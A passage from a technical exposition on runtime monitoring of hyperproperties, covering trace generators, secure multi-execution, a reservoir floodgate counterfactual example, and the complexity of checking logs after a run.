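The fourth method, for a loyalty scheme, also gave a violation on random inputs in under half a second. "Undecided" is the best possible result in the last column because minion detects violations but never reports that a program meets the requirement.

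If a program contains a loop, minion's static analysis either unrolls it a fixed number of times, and may miss violations in longer runs, or requires an engineer to state a condition that holds on every pass.

### Constructing the alternative execution

In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) use formulas that specify the source of each trace. Some quantifiers range over observed traces, and others range over the output of a generator, a function that takes observed traces and returns alternatives to them. The monitor can call the generator immediately, so it no longer has to wait until it observes a suitable trace.

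The monitor can reliably report that a trace has no partner only if the generator produces every execution the system allows. It can reliably confirm that a partner exists only if the generator produces no execution the system rules out. In both cases, the generated traces need to be accurate only in the respects the formula compares.

The first experiment used a simulated robot that crosses a grid to a secret target. An observer sees only which area of the grid the robot is in, and the sequence of areas must not depend on the target. On its own, the monitor needed up to hundreds of traces to find a leak. It never found one when the robot's public instructions listed more than nine areas, because too few runs then shared the same instructions. When a generator reran the robot on the same instructions, the monitor usually needed only one or two observed traces.

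The last experiment checked 30 C and C++ programs for generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two traces there is a third with the public behaviour of the first and the secret inputs of the second. The generator searched for the third trace by symbolic execution. A monitor that searched only 200 recorded traces reported violations in at least seven programs where the generator found every trace it needed. Those reports were wrong because the required traces existed but were not among the 200. The generator was often faster, but on one program it took 25 seconds, compared with 8 for the monitor.

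Generators can also return executions that the system would never produce. For a queue that several threads use at once, the monitor checked whether the operations could have happened one at a time with the same results. With two threads adding items and two removing them, the check took 2 seconds for 200 items and 25 seconds for 600, and it exceeded the 30-second limit for 800.

Another experiment concerned whether an observer could work out where a robot had started. A generator that returned every matching route was much slower than one that returned a single suitable route. If the system is deterministic, a comparison with inaction needs only one alternative for each run.

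### A controller beside a copy that does nothing

Chalupa and colleagues count secure multi-execution, an older security technique, as a use of generators. It runs a second copy of a program on the same public inputs but replaces the secrets with default values. One version compares the public outputs of the two copies. An engineer can compare a controller with inaction in the same way, using "gate shut" as the default.

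Suppose a reservoir starts at level 5 and the controller opens the gate in the second hour, which floods the field. A simulator receives the same rain but keeps the gate shut. Under the requirement G(h_c → X X h_r), whenever the real system has suffered harm (h_c), the simulated system must also have suffered harm (h_r) two hours later at the latest.

| Hour | Rain | Real system | Level in the copy | Verdict if the dam bursts above 10 | Verdict if it bursts above 14 |
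|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | nothing floods | 7 | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | 2 | gate opens, field floods | 9 | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | 2 | field still flooded | 11 | satisfied, because the town floods in the copy | undecided |
| 4 | 0 | field still flooded | 11 | satisfied | violated |

The monitor now gives a final verdict on a single real execution, which it could not do without the copy. But the verdict's reliability depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the rain gauge reads 20% too low, the level in the copy peaks at 9.8 instead of 11. The weak dam then holds in the simulation, and the monitor wrongly reports a violation.

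An engineer can test the simulator by running another copy with the controller's real commands and comparing the result with the real reservoir. Minion similarly gives no verdict if a recorded result contradicts its analysis of the program. A mismatch shows that the simulator is wrong, but a match leaves some of its assumptions untested. The open gate kept the real water low, so the comparison does not test whether the dam bursts at 10 or at 14, and the verdict depends on which is true. Evidence about the dam's strength has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection.

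The shared inputs must also be ones the controller does not influence, as in the example of the oncoming driver. Suppose the operators of a second dam upstream held back the third hour's water because they saw the gate open. If the simulator receives the recorded inflow of 0, the level in the copy stays at 9 and the weak dam holds. The monitor then reports the controller as at fault for the flood, even though opening the gate prevented a worse one. The simulator therefore has to include how the upstream operators would have reacted to a shut gate.

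The same arrangement can test whether an input caused a failure by running a copy that receives every input except that one. This but-for test misses the cause if a backup would have produced the failure anyway. To handle those cases, the monitor also needs copies that hold other variables at their observed values. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets to hold fixed, too many to simulate while the system runs unless n is small.

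### Analysing the log afterwards

After the run, the analyst has the whole trace and more time. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that checking during the run and checking afterwards call for different algorithms. A live monitor reads the traces forwards, using an automaton that can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. After the run, a program can read the traces backwards, using an automaton built in linear time. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that the backwards check takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the length of the traces, though that can hold only if the number of trace quantifiers is fixed. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete in the combined size of the log and the formula.

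The difficulty of checking a log also depends on how it is stored. Merging the common beginnings of traces gives a tree, and merging their common endings too gives a more compact acyclic graph. For a fixed formula, checking a tree needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, however often the quantifiers alternate. On the acyclic graph, a single switch from "for all" to "there is" in the formula makes the problem coNP-complete.

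A closed log also gives "for all, there is" formulas a definite answer, but only about the recorded traces. That answer can be wrong about the system, as it was in the false reports of noninterference violations. A monitor still cannot determine from a single execution alone, even after it ends, what would have happened without a.

With a system model, an analyst can search for contingencies, compute a temporal cause or check a counterfactual formula on the trace, but these methods are usually too slow for a live monitor. The early warnings based on probability-raising causes work for live monitoring because they depend only on the execution so far and on probabilities computed in advance.

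Later analysis is possible only if the system recorded enough data to rerun events with different commands. To check whether the floods would have happened with the floodgate shut, an analyst needs the hourly rainfall and the reservoir's starting level, as well as a log of the gate's commands and the resulting floods.
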